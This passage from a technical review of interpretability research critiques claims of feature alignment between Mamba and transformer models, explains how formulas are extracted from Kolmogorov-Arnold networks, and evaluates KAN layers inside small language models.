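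A feature with no match can still reflect something that both models represent. Suppose a model represents a group of related concepts in a two-dimensional plane. One SAE might describe the plane with two perpendicular directions, and another with the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, even though both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, show in a synthetic model that SAEs can recover such a subspace reliably while dividing it differently in each run. In real models, they found that features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features were mostly rare and tied to surface forms.

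Another option is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that converts both models' activations into one shared set of features and reconstructs each model's activations from those features. Researchers then check whether a feature contributes mainly to one model's reconstruction. A crosscoder removes the need to match separate dictionaries. However, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that the training objective rewards features that help to reconstruct both models, so a standard crosscoder tends to favour shared features over exclusive ones.

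### The claim that 99.98% of features align

A more recent comparison has a much more striking headline. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia-70M. They compared one middle layer of each model over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a feature as active on a token whenever its value was above zero, and measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

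$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both features are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}$$

For each of 12,288 Mamba features, Nagaraj and colleagues kept the highest score among 32,768 Pythia features. After seeing that these scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411, they defined "aligned" as a score above 0.35, and 12,285 features passed. They acknowledge that this threshold describes their data and is not an absolute standard. No feature would have passed a threshold of 0.5. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on about 52% of the tokens where the other is active.

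Whether that is a lot depends on how often the features are active. If two features are independent and are active on fractions $p$ and $q$ of tokens, their expected overlap is

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

When both are active equally often, this simplifies to $p/(2-p)$:

| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | Jaccard score expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
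| 10% | 0.053 |
| 38% | 0.235 |
| 50% | 0.333 |
| 58% | 0.408 |

For features active on 1% of tokens, a score of 0.35 would be about 70 times the chance level and good evidence of a real relationship. But unrelated features active on 38 to 58% of tokens would produce almost exactly the range of scores that Nagaraj and colleagues observed. The expected correlation between independent features is zero however often they are active, so correlation avoids this problem.

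Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features are active, so we can't tell from the 99.98% figure which of these cases is true. If each of Mamba's features were active on half of all tokens, about 6,000 would be active at once, and the SAE would have failed to be sparse. The example features look specific, with one responding to "External links" headings, but the examples show only where a feature is most active. The Jaccard score also counts every token where the feature is barely above zero.

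Searching for the best match makes frequently active features a bigger problem. In the chance formula, the score rises with $q$, so an unrelated Mamba feature's best match would tend to be the most frequently active Pythia feature. If that feature were active on every token, any Mamba feature active on more than 35% of tokens would count as aligned. It would help to know how many different Pythia features appear among the 12,288 best matches.

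The narrow range is also surprising because Wang and colleagues found many almost perfect matches between Mamba-130M and a similar Pythia model, whereas no pair here exceeds 0.411. This could be partly because very weak activations hardly affect a correlation but count fully in a Jaccard score. The models, layers and direction of the search also differ.

### Building a chance baseline

Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that future work could sample random pairs of features as a baseline. The reported scores are the best of 32,768 attempts, so that baseline would be too low unless it included the same search.

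*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes how to do this. The experimenter shuffles one model's data so that its activations no longer line up with the other model's inputs, repeats the whole search and records the best score. Doing this many times gives the range of best scores that unrelated data would produce. A high percentile of these scores, $\tau$, becomes the new zero, and a natural way to rescale a score $s$ above it is $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$. A Jaccard score of 0.38 would become 0.07 if $\tau$ were 0.333, but would remain about 0.38 if $\tau$ were 0.005. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same approach for searches over pairs of layers.

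For language models, shuffling whole passages would be safer than shuffling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens are related and some features may depend on position. Nagaraj and colleagues already divided their text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so they could shuffle those sequences.

Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that networks converge on a common representation as they grow, even when one processes images and the other text. After they calibrated the similarity scores against a baseline, the evidence from measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, but the models still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

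Nagaraj and colleagues also suggest that Mamba's limited recurrent state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. One Mamba feature responded to URL slashes, hyphens and capital letters, while its best match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after timestamps in tables. But Mamba's dictionary was less than half the size of Pythia's, and a smaller dictionary can also combine unrelated details. The SAE was trained on the residual stream, not the recurrent state, so it gives no direct evidence that the state was full. Nagaraj and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, which is reasonable for a single pair of features.

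### Similar features, different uses

Even a well-calibrated match does not show that two models use a feature in the same way. For example, in *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals in the vectors that language models assign to the numbers 0 to 999. Transformers, Mamba and older recurrent networks called LSTMs all had strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Counts of how often each number appears in the training text, which involve no model, also had strong patterns with these periods.

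These patterns could help with arithmetic, since one that repeats every 10 numbers corresponds to the last digit. To test whether the models had organised numbers by last digit, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover that digit from each vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer and 80 on Mamba-2, when each model was trained with the better of two algorithms. It scored near 0 on an LSTM trained on the same text, although the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

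For example, each number can be written as $n = 2m + r$, where $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and represented by the single value $r + Bm$. If $B = 0.001$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.5 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.5, so one cut-off separates them. If $B = 2$, the even numbers become 0, 2, 4, ... and the odd ones 1, 3, 5, .... No single cut-off separates these, even though the average difference between odd and even is still 1 and the pattern with period 2 is just as strong.

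The result is partly encouraging for the comparison with Mamba, because Mamba-2 and the transformer shared both the pattern and the more useful structure. The LSTM also learned this structure when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which transformers and Mamba both have. However, a probe can't show that Mamba-2 or the transformer uses the structure.

Matched features are even weaker evidence that the two models use the same algorithms. Both can continue a repeated pattern, but Mamba tends to store the relevant pair one token later, which a comparison of residual streams would not reveal. Such a comparison also leaves out Mamba's recurrent state, where Wang and Reid could read some concepts that were missing from the residual stream. A more direct test would change a matched feature in both models and check whether their outputs change in the same way. Neither Wang and colleagues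 nor Nagaraj and colleagues did this.

Both studies used small models, with at most about 160 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also point out that SAEs find only some of a model's features, and that the architectures may differ in the rare features SAEs miss. Their two models were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, and used the same tokenizer. This makes the comparison of architectures fairer, but the shared training text could explain much of the similarity.

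Fu and colleagues separated these influences by changing the text while keeping the architecture fixed. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to its overall frequency, the repeating patterns remained but the probe did no better than chance. A similar experiment could train a transformer and a Mamba model on each of two datasets, then test whether SAE features match better between models with the same architecture or models with the same training text.

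## How a KAN computes and how a formula is read from it

Unlike the Mamba models in the previous sections, most of the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) that researchers have tried to interpret are small and do not process tokens. They take in a few numbers, such as the amounts of each ingredient in a concrete mix, and predict another number, such as the concrete's strength. Researchers hope to recognise the learned curves as familiar functions, such as a sine or a square, and write down a formula for the whole network.

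### The theorem and how KANs depart from it

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that every continuous function of $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, has the form

$$f = \Phi_1(s_1) + \Phi_2(s_2) + \cdots + \Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}), \qquad s_q = \phi_{q,1}(x_1) + \cdots + \phi_{q,n}(x_n)$$

Each $\Phi_q$ and $\phi_{q,p}$ has one input and one output, so only addition combines the inputs. A function of two inputs needs at most five outer functions and ten inner ones.

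The theorem was of little practical use in machine learning because its one-input functions can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and training cannot find such functions. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the one-input functions and sums, but makes the functions smooth and allows any number of layers of any width. The theorem does not guarantee that such a network can represent a given function, but Liu and colleagues hope that most functions in science have a simple enough structure to be represented this way. For example, $\exp(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2))$ needs only smooth curves if the network has three layers, for the squares, the sines and the exponential. With the theorem's two layers, a smooth version may not exist.

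Node $j$ in layer $l+1$ of a KAN adds up the values that arrive on its edges:

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_i \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

Researchers describe a network by the number of nodes in each layer. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has $2 \times 5 + 5 \times 1 = 15$ edge functions.

Each edge function is the sum of a fixed curve and a flexible one:

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s \sum_{m=1}^{G+k} c_m B_m(x)$$

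The functions $B_m$ are B-splines, smooth bumps that each cover a short stretch of the input range. $G$ is the grid size and $k$ is the degree of the polynomial pieces, usually 3. Training sets the coefficients $c_m$, which raise or lower the curve locally. The grid also moves during training to cover the edge's inputs, so the curve is reliable only within their range.

A finer grid lets a curve follow more detail, including noise. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on 1,000 examples of $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ and found that test error was lowest at about 50 intervals and that the network overfitted with finer grids. A [2, 1, 1] KAN, which has just enough edges for this function, reached an even lower error.

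### From curves to a formula

Someone who does not know the formula cannot choose the [2, 1, 1] shape in advance, so Liu and colleagues start with a network that is too large and shrink it.

The first step is to train the network with two sparsity penalties. The size of an edge, $|\phi|_1$, is the average absolute value of its output over the data. One penalty is the sum of these sizes. The other is the entropy of each layer,

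$$S = -\sum_e p_e \log p_e$$

where $p_e$ is edge $e$'s share of the layer's total size. Two edges of size 1 have the same total as one edge of size 2 and one of size 0, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. The second penalty therefore favours a few large edges over many small ones.

Next, the software prunes the network. It keeps a hidden node only if its largest incoming edge and its largest outgoing edge both exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. In the example, this removes four of the five hidden nodes and leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves.

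The user then plots the curves, which here look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential, and assigns a symbol to each. For a candidate function $g$, the software looks for four numbers that make

$$\phi(x) \approx c\,g(ax+b)+d$$

It searches a grid of values for $a$ and $b$ and finds $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. It can also suggest candidate functions to a user who doesn't recognise a curve.

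Finally, the user retrains the remaining numbers. In the example, the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the result is the right formula, $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

The error before retraining measures how well the symbols describe the network that produced the curves. Retraining makes the formula more accurate, but the error then measures how well the formula fits the data, and a formula can fit the data well even if the original network computed something else. Measuring a KAN's error before the final retraining would be similar to the test in the modular addition study described earlier, which replaced parts of a transformer with formulas and measured performance directly.

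### Predicting the signature of a knot

Liu and colleagues take their main mathematical example from knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that doesn't change when one deforms the loop without cutting it. A Google DeepMind team had earlier trained an ordinary network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. The team then checked which inputs mattered most, and this led them to a new theorem.

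Liu and colleagues trained a [17, 1, 14] KAN on the same problem, with one output for each possible value of the signature. It was right 81.6% of the time with about 200 parameters, while DeepMind's network had reached 78.0% with about 300,000. But DeepMind's network was much larger than the task required. A lab at Georgia Tech soon reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, which makes the KAN result weaker evidence for KANs than it looks.

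The largest edges in the KAN came from three geometric measurements, $\mu_r$, $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues trained smaller KANs on these three and turned them into formulas:

| Formula for the signature | How it was found | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda\mu_r/(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)$ | By mathematicians, guided by DeepMind's network | 83.1% |
| Nested exponentials with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent | From a [3, 2, 1] KAN | 84.0% |
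| $\lambda\mu_r/(1.27\mu_r^2+0.74\mu_i^2+0.65\mu_i)$, after dividing top and bottom by 4.76 | From a [3, 2, 1] KAN, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| A ratio that uses only $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$ | From two KANs, one for each half of the fraction | 77.8% |
| A sum of a sine, an absolute value and an exponential | From a [3, 1] KAN | 62.6% |

The most accurate formula is the hardest to read. The third formula is much easier to read, but only because the researchers assumed a form similar to the known answer. Its values agree almost perfectly with those of the mathematicians' formula ($r^2 = 0.997$), even though the denominators differ, so it is hard to choose between the two from the data. The mathematicians' formula has better support because they also proved a bound on how far it can be from twice the signature.

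Liu and colleagues also searched for relations among all 18 invariants without choosing one to predict. They recovered three relations, all of which mathematicians already knew.

### Two ways to multiply

A KAN node can only add, so a network that multiplies two numbers must do so indirectly. One way is to use squares:

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}$$

For $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, this gives $(25-1)/4 = 6$. Another is to use logarithms, $xy = \exp(\log x + \log y)$, which also gives 6. The two identities correspond to different networks:

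| | Squares | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | [2, 2, 1] | [2, 1, 1] |
| First-layer curves | Straight lines | Logarithms |
| Hidden values for 3 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 1.792 |
| Final step | $25/4 - 1/4 = 6$ | $e^{1.792} = 6$ |
| Output if the first hidden value rises by 1 | 8.75 | 16.31 |
| Negative inputs | Work | Undefined |

Both formulas are readable and exact for positive numbers. Each correctly describes how one network multiplies, though neither is the only correct account of multiplication. The second-to-last row shows how an experimenter could tell the networks apart. Their outputs on ordinary positive inputs are identical, but changing a hidden value, as in activation patching, has a different effect in each.

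Trained KANs also differ in the identity they use to multiply. Liu and colleagues' KAN used a third identity, $2xy = (x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, describes a trained KAN that used the difference of squares.

A KAN can reveal an unexpected identity. Relativity combines two velocities $u$ and $v$, measured as fractions of the speed of light, as $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. Liu and colleagues expected a KAN to need five layers for this formula because it contains a multiplication and a division. Training found a two-layer solution that matches the equivalent form $\tanh(\mathrm{artanh}\,u+\mathrm{artanh}\,v)$, which converts the velocities into quantities that add, called rapidities. Someone who had never heard of rapidity could have discovered it from the network's curves.

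Any of these equivalent formulas may be enough for a scientist who wants to know the function, but someone who wants to know how a particular network works needs the formula that matches its hidden values. Even then, a reader can interpret a curve's shape but not its vertical offset, because raising one edge function by 1 and lowering another edge function into the same node by 1 leaves every output unchanged.

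### What KAN 2.0 adds

*KAN 2.0* introduced nodes that multiply their inputs. A network with these nodes, trained on $xy$, used one of them, and all its curves were straight lines. This is much easier to recognise as multiplication than a difference of squares.

The paper also replaces the original measure of an edge's importance, the size of the edge's own output, which can be large even if later layers don't use it. The new score is computed backwards from the network's output, dividing each node's score among its incoming edges according to how much each edge's output varies. In $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, all four inputs matter equally. The old measure ranked $x_3$ and $x_4$ above the others, while the new one gave all four about the same score.

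A compiler works in the opposite direction, turning a known formula into a KAN that the user can then train further on data. It handled all 120 equations in a benchmark drawn from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. Compiled networks could also help test interpretability methods, because the formula each network computes is known in advance.

Another tool looks for structure in the function as a whole. For instance, if $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y$ is zero everywhere, the effects of $x$ and $y$ add. The tool repeats such tests to build a tree showing which inputs combine first. For two test functions, it found the correct trees from both KANs and ordinary networks, so this kind of interpretability doesn't require a KAN.

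Results can still depend on the random seed. The researchers trained KANs to predict relativistic mass, $m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, and supplied $\beta = v/c$ and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ as extra inputs. One seed gave the simplest answer, $m_0\gamma$, but another gave a network that used both $\beta$ and $\gamma$. To choose between them, they removed each input in turn and retrained. The error was $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$ without $\gamma$ and $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ without $\beta$, which correctly favours $\gamma$. This test works well when there are only two explanations to compare.

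### Why a network of visible curves can be hard to understand

A KAN's curves are easy to plot, but there can be a lot of them. One network that predicts the strength of concrete from 13 inputs has 32 hidden nodes and 448 curves. Each hidden node adds up 13 curves, and the sum usually doesn't match any named physical quantity. The next curve takes that sum as its input, so knowing that the curve looks like a sine doesn't help much. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symbolic—KAN* that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an ordinary network.

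Small networks can also be hard to read, because training optimizes only the output. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a [2, 2, 1, 1] KAN on $\sin(x+y^2)$. It fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves looked like a sine or a square. When they added a mechanism for removing edges, the first layer resembled $x$ and $y^2$, but the sine was spread over the two remaining layers, so a reader would have to combine their curves to recognise it.

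Multiplication nodes can also hide a formula, because different pairs of curves can give the same product. A network can compute $\sin(x)/x$ by multiplying $\sin x$ by $1/x$, or by multiplying $g(x)\sin x$ by $1/(x\,g(x))$ for any function $g$ that is never zero. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) reports that a standard KAN learned this function accurately with curves that no short formula could describe.

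### Unstable symbols and fitting in context

Even when a curve has a simple shape, several symbols may fit it. For example, $\cos x$ and $1-x^2/2$ differ by less than 0.0004 between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. A small change in the trained curve can change which one fits better, although the two functions differ greatly further from zero. The standard procedure also chooses each symbol separately, so it ignores how an error on one edge affects the rest of the network.

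The method in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses symbols by their effect on the whole network. It takes the most important edge that is still a spline and tries 25 candidate functions on it. After each substitution, it retrains the whole network for 100 steps and measures the prediction error. It keeps the candidate with the lowest error and moves on to the next edge. This takes 2,500 training steps per edge, so the paper also tests a version that needs less computation, in which the network learns weights for all the candidates during training.

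They compared the methods on ten physics equations, varying the network's width, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the number of rounds of pruning. In-context selection had the lowest median error on seven equations. In the best case, it cut the standard method's error by 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.0212. On the other three equations, the standard method did best when applied to a KAN with Gaussian bumps in place of splines. In a test of different random seeds, the version that needs less computation produced no usable result on two of the ten equations, possibly because it pruned good candidates too early.

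This is good evidence that choosing symbols one edge at a time causes avoidable errors. It is weaker evidence that the new formulas are correct, because the main measure was prediction error and the researchers assessed the formulas' consistency only qualitatively. The method also retrains the network after every candidate, so its final formula may describe the data better than it describes the original network.

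### Building the symbols into training

Bagrow and Bongard's softly symbolified KAN (S2KAN) selects simple functions during training instead of converting curves afterward. Each edge starts as a sum of simple functions, such as $x$, $\sin x$ and $1/x$, and a spline. Every term has a gate that training can close, and the loss penalizes each open gate. If the simple functions are not enough, the edge can keep its spline.

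Symbolic fidelity is the share of active edges that a short formula can match within a set tolerance. The table gives medians for standard KANs first and S2KANs second. For these results, a formula can have at most two terms, and its error can be at most 1% of the curve's standard deviation.

| Prediction task | Accuracy ($R^2$) | Parameters | Symbolic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aerofoil | 0.911 / 0.912 | 450 / 104 | 27% / 50% |
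| Strength of concrete | 0.915 / 0.894 | 6,720 / 76 | 3% / 85% |
| Output of a power plant | 0.932 / 0.937 | 375 / 37 | 0% / 64% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.696 / 0.682 | 450 / 61 | 0% / 39% |

Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that the fidelity score can favour S2KAN, because the functions used for scoring overlap with those supplied in training. The smaller networks are still a real gain, and a test on concrete strength gives more independent support. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the standard KAN predicted a drop of more than 1 megapascal at some point for 63.5% of recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN. S2KAN did better on this test despite a slightly higher overall error. The two methods also differ in their loss functions, so the result doesn't show that the symbols caused the improvement.

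S2KAN was less accurate than the standard KAN on some problems where the exact formula was known. On ten benchmark functions with three network shapes each, the standard KAN's typical error was below 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 23 for S2KAN. The worst case was $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$. With one of the larger shapes, a short formula could match every active edge of the typical S2KAN, but the network's $R^2$ was only 0.80. The standard KAN had an almost perfect $R^2$ but a symbolic fidelity of 12.5%. Matching every edge to a short formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the network computes the right function.

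A similar problem appeared in a simulated ecosystem of three species whose populations vary chaotically. At the standard penalty, S2KAN's one-step error was about five times that of the KAN, and the typical model lost the chaotic behaviour. A weaker penalty mostly restored that behaviour but reduced the model's size less.

Symbolic-KAN goes further and allows each unit only one function in the end. A unit first computes a weighted sum $s = w \cdot h + b$ of the previous layer's values $h$, then applies a function that training has selected from a list:

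$$\text{output} = A\,f(\gamma s+\beta)+B$$

This makes the choice of symbol part of the network, so no curve fitting is needed afterwards. But the formula also describes an ordinary neuron whose activation function comes from a list. The design brings back the weights $w$, which the original KAN had eliminated, and a unit that mixes many inputs can be hard to interpret even if $f$ is a plain sine. Faroughi and colleagues report that the design recovers the correct functions in regression problems and dynamical systems. They don't claim that it solves extrapolation beyond the training data.

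### Choosing the network's depth

Replacing curves with symbols does not help much if the network has too many layers, as in the $\sin(x+y^2)$ example. Bagrow and Bongard's architectures let training choose the depth as well as the edges. In one version, every layer has its own output, called an exit, and training gradually settles on one exit. In another, each layer also receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so the network can bypass layers it doesn't need.

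Removing edges without choosing the depth made the networks smaller but less accurate on all ten benchmark functions. Combining edge removal with either way of choosing the depth generally made the networks both smaller and more accurate than standard KANs. On the concrete data, a network with all three mechanisms had an average error of 4.87 megapascals with 64 contributing edges, compared with 4.91 megapascals and 351 edges for the standard KAN. On the simulated ecosystem, however, removing edges again reduced accuracy.

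This is probably the most direct answer to the complaint that KANs have too many curves, since it removes more than four fifths of them without reducing accuracy on the concrete task. But 64 curves that feed into one another are still a lot to understand, and Bagrow and Bongard measured the networks' size and depth, not how well people could read them.

### Splines, cost and high dimensions

In their critical survey *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024, revised 2025), Hou, Ji and colleagues argue that the benefits of KANs come mainly from splines. A spline is a weighted sum of fixed bumps, so an edge function amounts to fixed features followed by a linear layer. On this view, a KAN is an ordinary network with unusually flexible activation functions.

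That is a fair objection to calling KANs a fundamentally new kind of network, but it matters less for interpretability, because any edge function with one input can be plotted, whatever it is made of. The choice of bumps does affect the formulas that researchers extract. In Sovrano and colleagues' test of random seeds, neither splines nor Gaussian bumps were consistently better. Switching from splines to Gaussian bumps lowered the standard method's average error from 107 to 0.49 on one equation and raised it from 0.06 to 0.85 on another.

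KANs also take a lot of compute. With a grid size of 5 and cubic splines, a KAN layer has about 11 times as many parameters as an ordinary layer of the same width. Hou and colleagues cite slowdowns of between 1.36 and 100 times. Liu and colleagues say their own version is typically 10 times slower to train, but argue that a KAN can be much smaller than an ordinary network for the same task. Pruning and symbolic functions can shrink the final model further, as the S2KAN results show, but only after the larger network has been trained. In-context selection adds more computation.

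The boldest theoretical claim is that KANs escape the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the resources needed to approximate a function as its number of inputs increases. Under the usual estimate for cubic pieces, error falls in proportion to $P^{-4/n}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, doubling the parameters reduces the error by less than 3%. Liu and colleagues prove that for a suitable KAN the error is at most

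$$C\,G^{-4}$$

so doubling the grid size reduces this bound by a factor of 16, however many inputs there are.

The proof assumes that the function has an exact representation as a KAN with smooth edge functions. Many functions may not have one of a manageable size. The constant $C$ also depends on that representation, and Liu and colleagues leave open how it grows with the number of inputs. Their test with 100 inputs used $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{100}\sum_i \sin^2(\pi x_i/2)\big)$, which they chose because a [100, 1, 1] KAN can represent it exactly. The result is therefore useful for functions with this kind of structure but gives little information about high-dimensional functions in general.

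Hou and colleagues are right that the general claim lacks proof, but one of their arguments doesn't apply to KANs. They point out that splines defined on a grid over all the inputs need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. KANs don't use such grids, since each of their splines has a single input. The newer variants don't settle the question either, because learning the depth and the edges can help find a simple structure only where one exists.

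Comparisons suggest that this structure is common in formulas and less common elsewhere. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that compared KANs with ordinary networks matched on either parameter count or computation. KANs were better at recovering formulas but worse at general machine learning, vision, audio and language tasks. KANs don't always do better even on formulas. Liu and colleagues found the two about equally accurate on average across a set of physics equations. The weaker language results are a reason for caution about using KAN layers in language models, where the inputs to each curve are also much harder to name than the age of a concrete sample.

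## KAN layers inside language models

A feed-forward layer in a language model takes in hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers, so a KAN layer that replaces it learns curves with unlabeled axes. In *KAN for Language Models*, a talk on work at the University of São Paulo, Alves gives two reasons to try it anyway: feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and they process each token separately, which suits the single-input functions that a KAN learns. The benefit is less clear for attention, which compares tokens, so the São Paulo researchers kept ordinary attention in their main model.

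### An audit of 884,736 curves

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters to chat in the character of a fish. Its residual stream is 384 numbers wide. Each feed-forward layer is a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs, giving 147,456 edge functions per layer and 884,736 in total. The model was small enough for them to reconstruct every edge function from the weights, using 200 points across its input range.

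They measured how far each curve $f$ is from a straight line:

$$\text{nonlinearity} = \frac{\lVert f - f_{\text{lin}}\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

Here $f_{\text{lin}}$ is the best-fitting line and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the typical size (root mean square) over the 200 points. A straight line scores 0, and $x^2$ between $-1$ and 1 scores 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.1, 87.8% of the edges were nonlinear. Only 0.4% were inactive, meaning their typical output was at most 0.01.

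The 87.8% figure is weak evidence of what the model learned. When the researchers repeated the audit on BabyLM, a corpus of about 10 million words chosen to resemble what children hear and read, 88.4% of edges were nonlinear after training, compared with 88.7% in a network with random weights. Both percentages are high because every edge function includes a SiLU term, and SiLU alone has a nonlinearity score of about 0.23 between $-1$ and 1.

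Nonlinearity doesn't distinguish KANs from ordinary feed-forward layers either. Varying one input of an MLP while holding the others at zero produced curves with a median nonlinearity score of 0.28, the same as the KAN's. The KAN's real advantage for interpretability is that each edge's contribution to its output doesn't depend on the other inputs, whereas the MLP curves are valid only while the other inputs stay at zero.

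### What the grid imposes and what training adds

A better test of readability is whether a short formula fits the curve. The researchers tried six smooth functions on the 50 edges with the largest outputs, apparently in each layer, and counted a fit as successful if it explained at least 99% of the curve's variation ($R^2 \ge 0.99$). In the main model, 97% of these edges passed. This result covers at most 300 of the model's 884,736 curves.

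The main model had a grid size of only 2, so each spline was a sum of five bumps and could not take a very complicated shape. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers trained the same model with finer grids. They also computed the share of the variation among a layer's curves that four standard shapes could account for, in both trained and untrained networks.

| Grid size | Validation loss | Most active edges fitted by a formula | Variation covered by four shapes, trained | Variation covered by four shapes, untrained |
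|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% | 75% | 65% |

The curves at grid size 2 are therefore simple mostly because the grid is coarse. Every edge function is a mixture of six fixed curves (five bumps and a SiLU term), so it is unsurprising that four shapes cover 99.9% of the variation, the same share as with random weights.

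At grid size 2, training improved the formula fits. The formulas fitted about 63% of the most active edges in an untrained network and 93 to 97% in trained ones. The BabyLM models showed almost the same gap, with 64.3% untrained and 92.8% trained. Training thus makes the most active curves smoother, but this makes them more readable only if the grid is coarse enough for most of them to match a formula.

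The researchers describe the three models' validation losses as comparable, which is fair for grid sizes 2 and 5 but less so for 10. The rise from 0.288 to 0.371 is several times larger than the differences between most of the architectures they compare later, so poor training could explain part of the result in the last row. It can't easily explain the fall in fits from 97% to 18.7%, because loss rose much less there. At grid size 20 the fits fell to 1%, but that model barely learned the task.

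A successful fit also means less here than it did for the physics equations in the previous section, because the formula's inputs have no names. The physics formulas had known quantities as inputs, so a sine or a square could be checked against a law. The researchers say that their fits here are not discoveries of symbolic laws.

### Pruning edges and pruning neurons

The audit was useful for finding edges to remove. The researchers ranked all the edges by typical output and set the lowest to zero. Removing the lowest 20 to 25% raised the loss by less than 0.005. Removing 10% at random raised the loss more than removing the lowest 30%.

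Ordinary feed-forward layers also contain a lot that can go. The researchers ranked the hidden neurons of a matching MLP by their activation on text and removed the weakest. These are the losses after removal:

| Share removed | KAN edges, by activity | KAN edges, at random | MLP neurons, by activation | MLP neurons, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 20% | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
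| 40% | 0.302 | 0.873 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 1.873 | 0.358 | 0.506 |

The KAN degrades slightly less from its own starting point, but the MLP starts from a lower loss, and the two are still about level at 50%. The KAN method is convenient because it computes activity from the weights, without running the model on any text. Its success shows that the sizes of the curves are informative, but it doesn't depend on anyone understanding their shapes.

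### KAN layers as replacements for the MLP

In these experiments, "KAN layer" refers to two quite different kinds of design. In the audited model, every connection has its own spline. The other kind keeps the two large matrices of an ordinary MLP and replaces only the fixed nonlinearity, applying learned functions shared by groups of channels before each matrix. One version uses Chebyshev polynomials, and the other, GR-KAN, uses ratios of polynomials.

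The researchers compared the second kind with an ordinary MLP and with SwiGLU, the gated feed-forward layer in many current language models. They trained ten models with each type of layer on BabyLM, all with about 13.8 million parameters. The main benchmark, BLiMP, has 59,875 pairs of sentences and tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, so chance is 50%.

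| Feed-forward layer | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| Chebyshev | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| GR-KAN | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The differences in loss are small but reliable across the ten copies, though they don't translate consistently into better grammar scores. GR-KAN beats the MLP by a statistically significant 0.7 points on BLiMP, but the MLP is ahead on the supplement. All four scored at chance on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, so it can't be used to compare them.

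The more important result for interpretability is that models with a separate function on every connection scored lower than the four designs in the table. On a faster version of BLiMP, the spline KAN and MLPEdge, which uses tiny neural networks in place of splines, both scored about 59%, compared with about 63% for the four designs. The KAN layers that match an MLP therefore lack the separate connection functions that a researcher could plot one by one.

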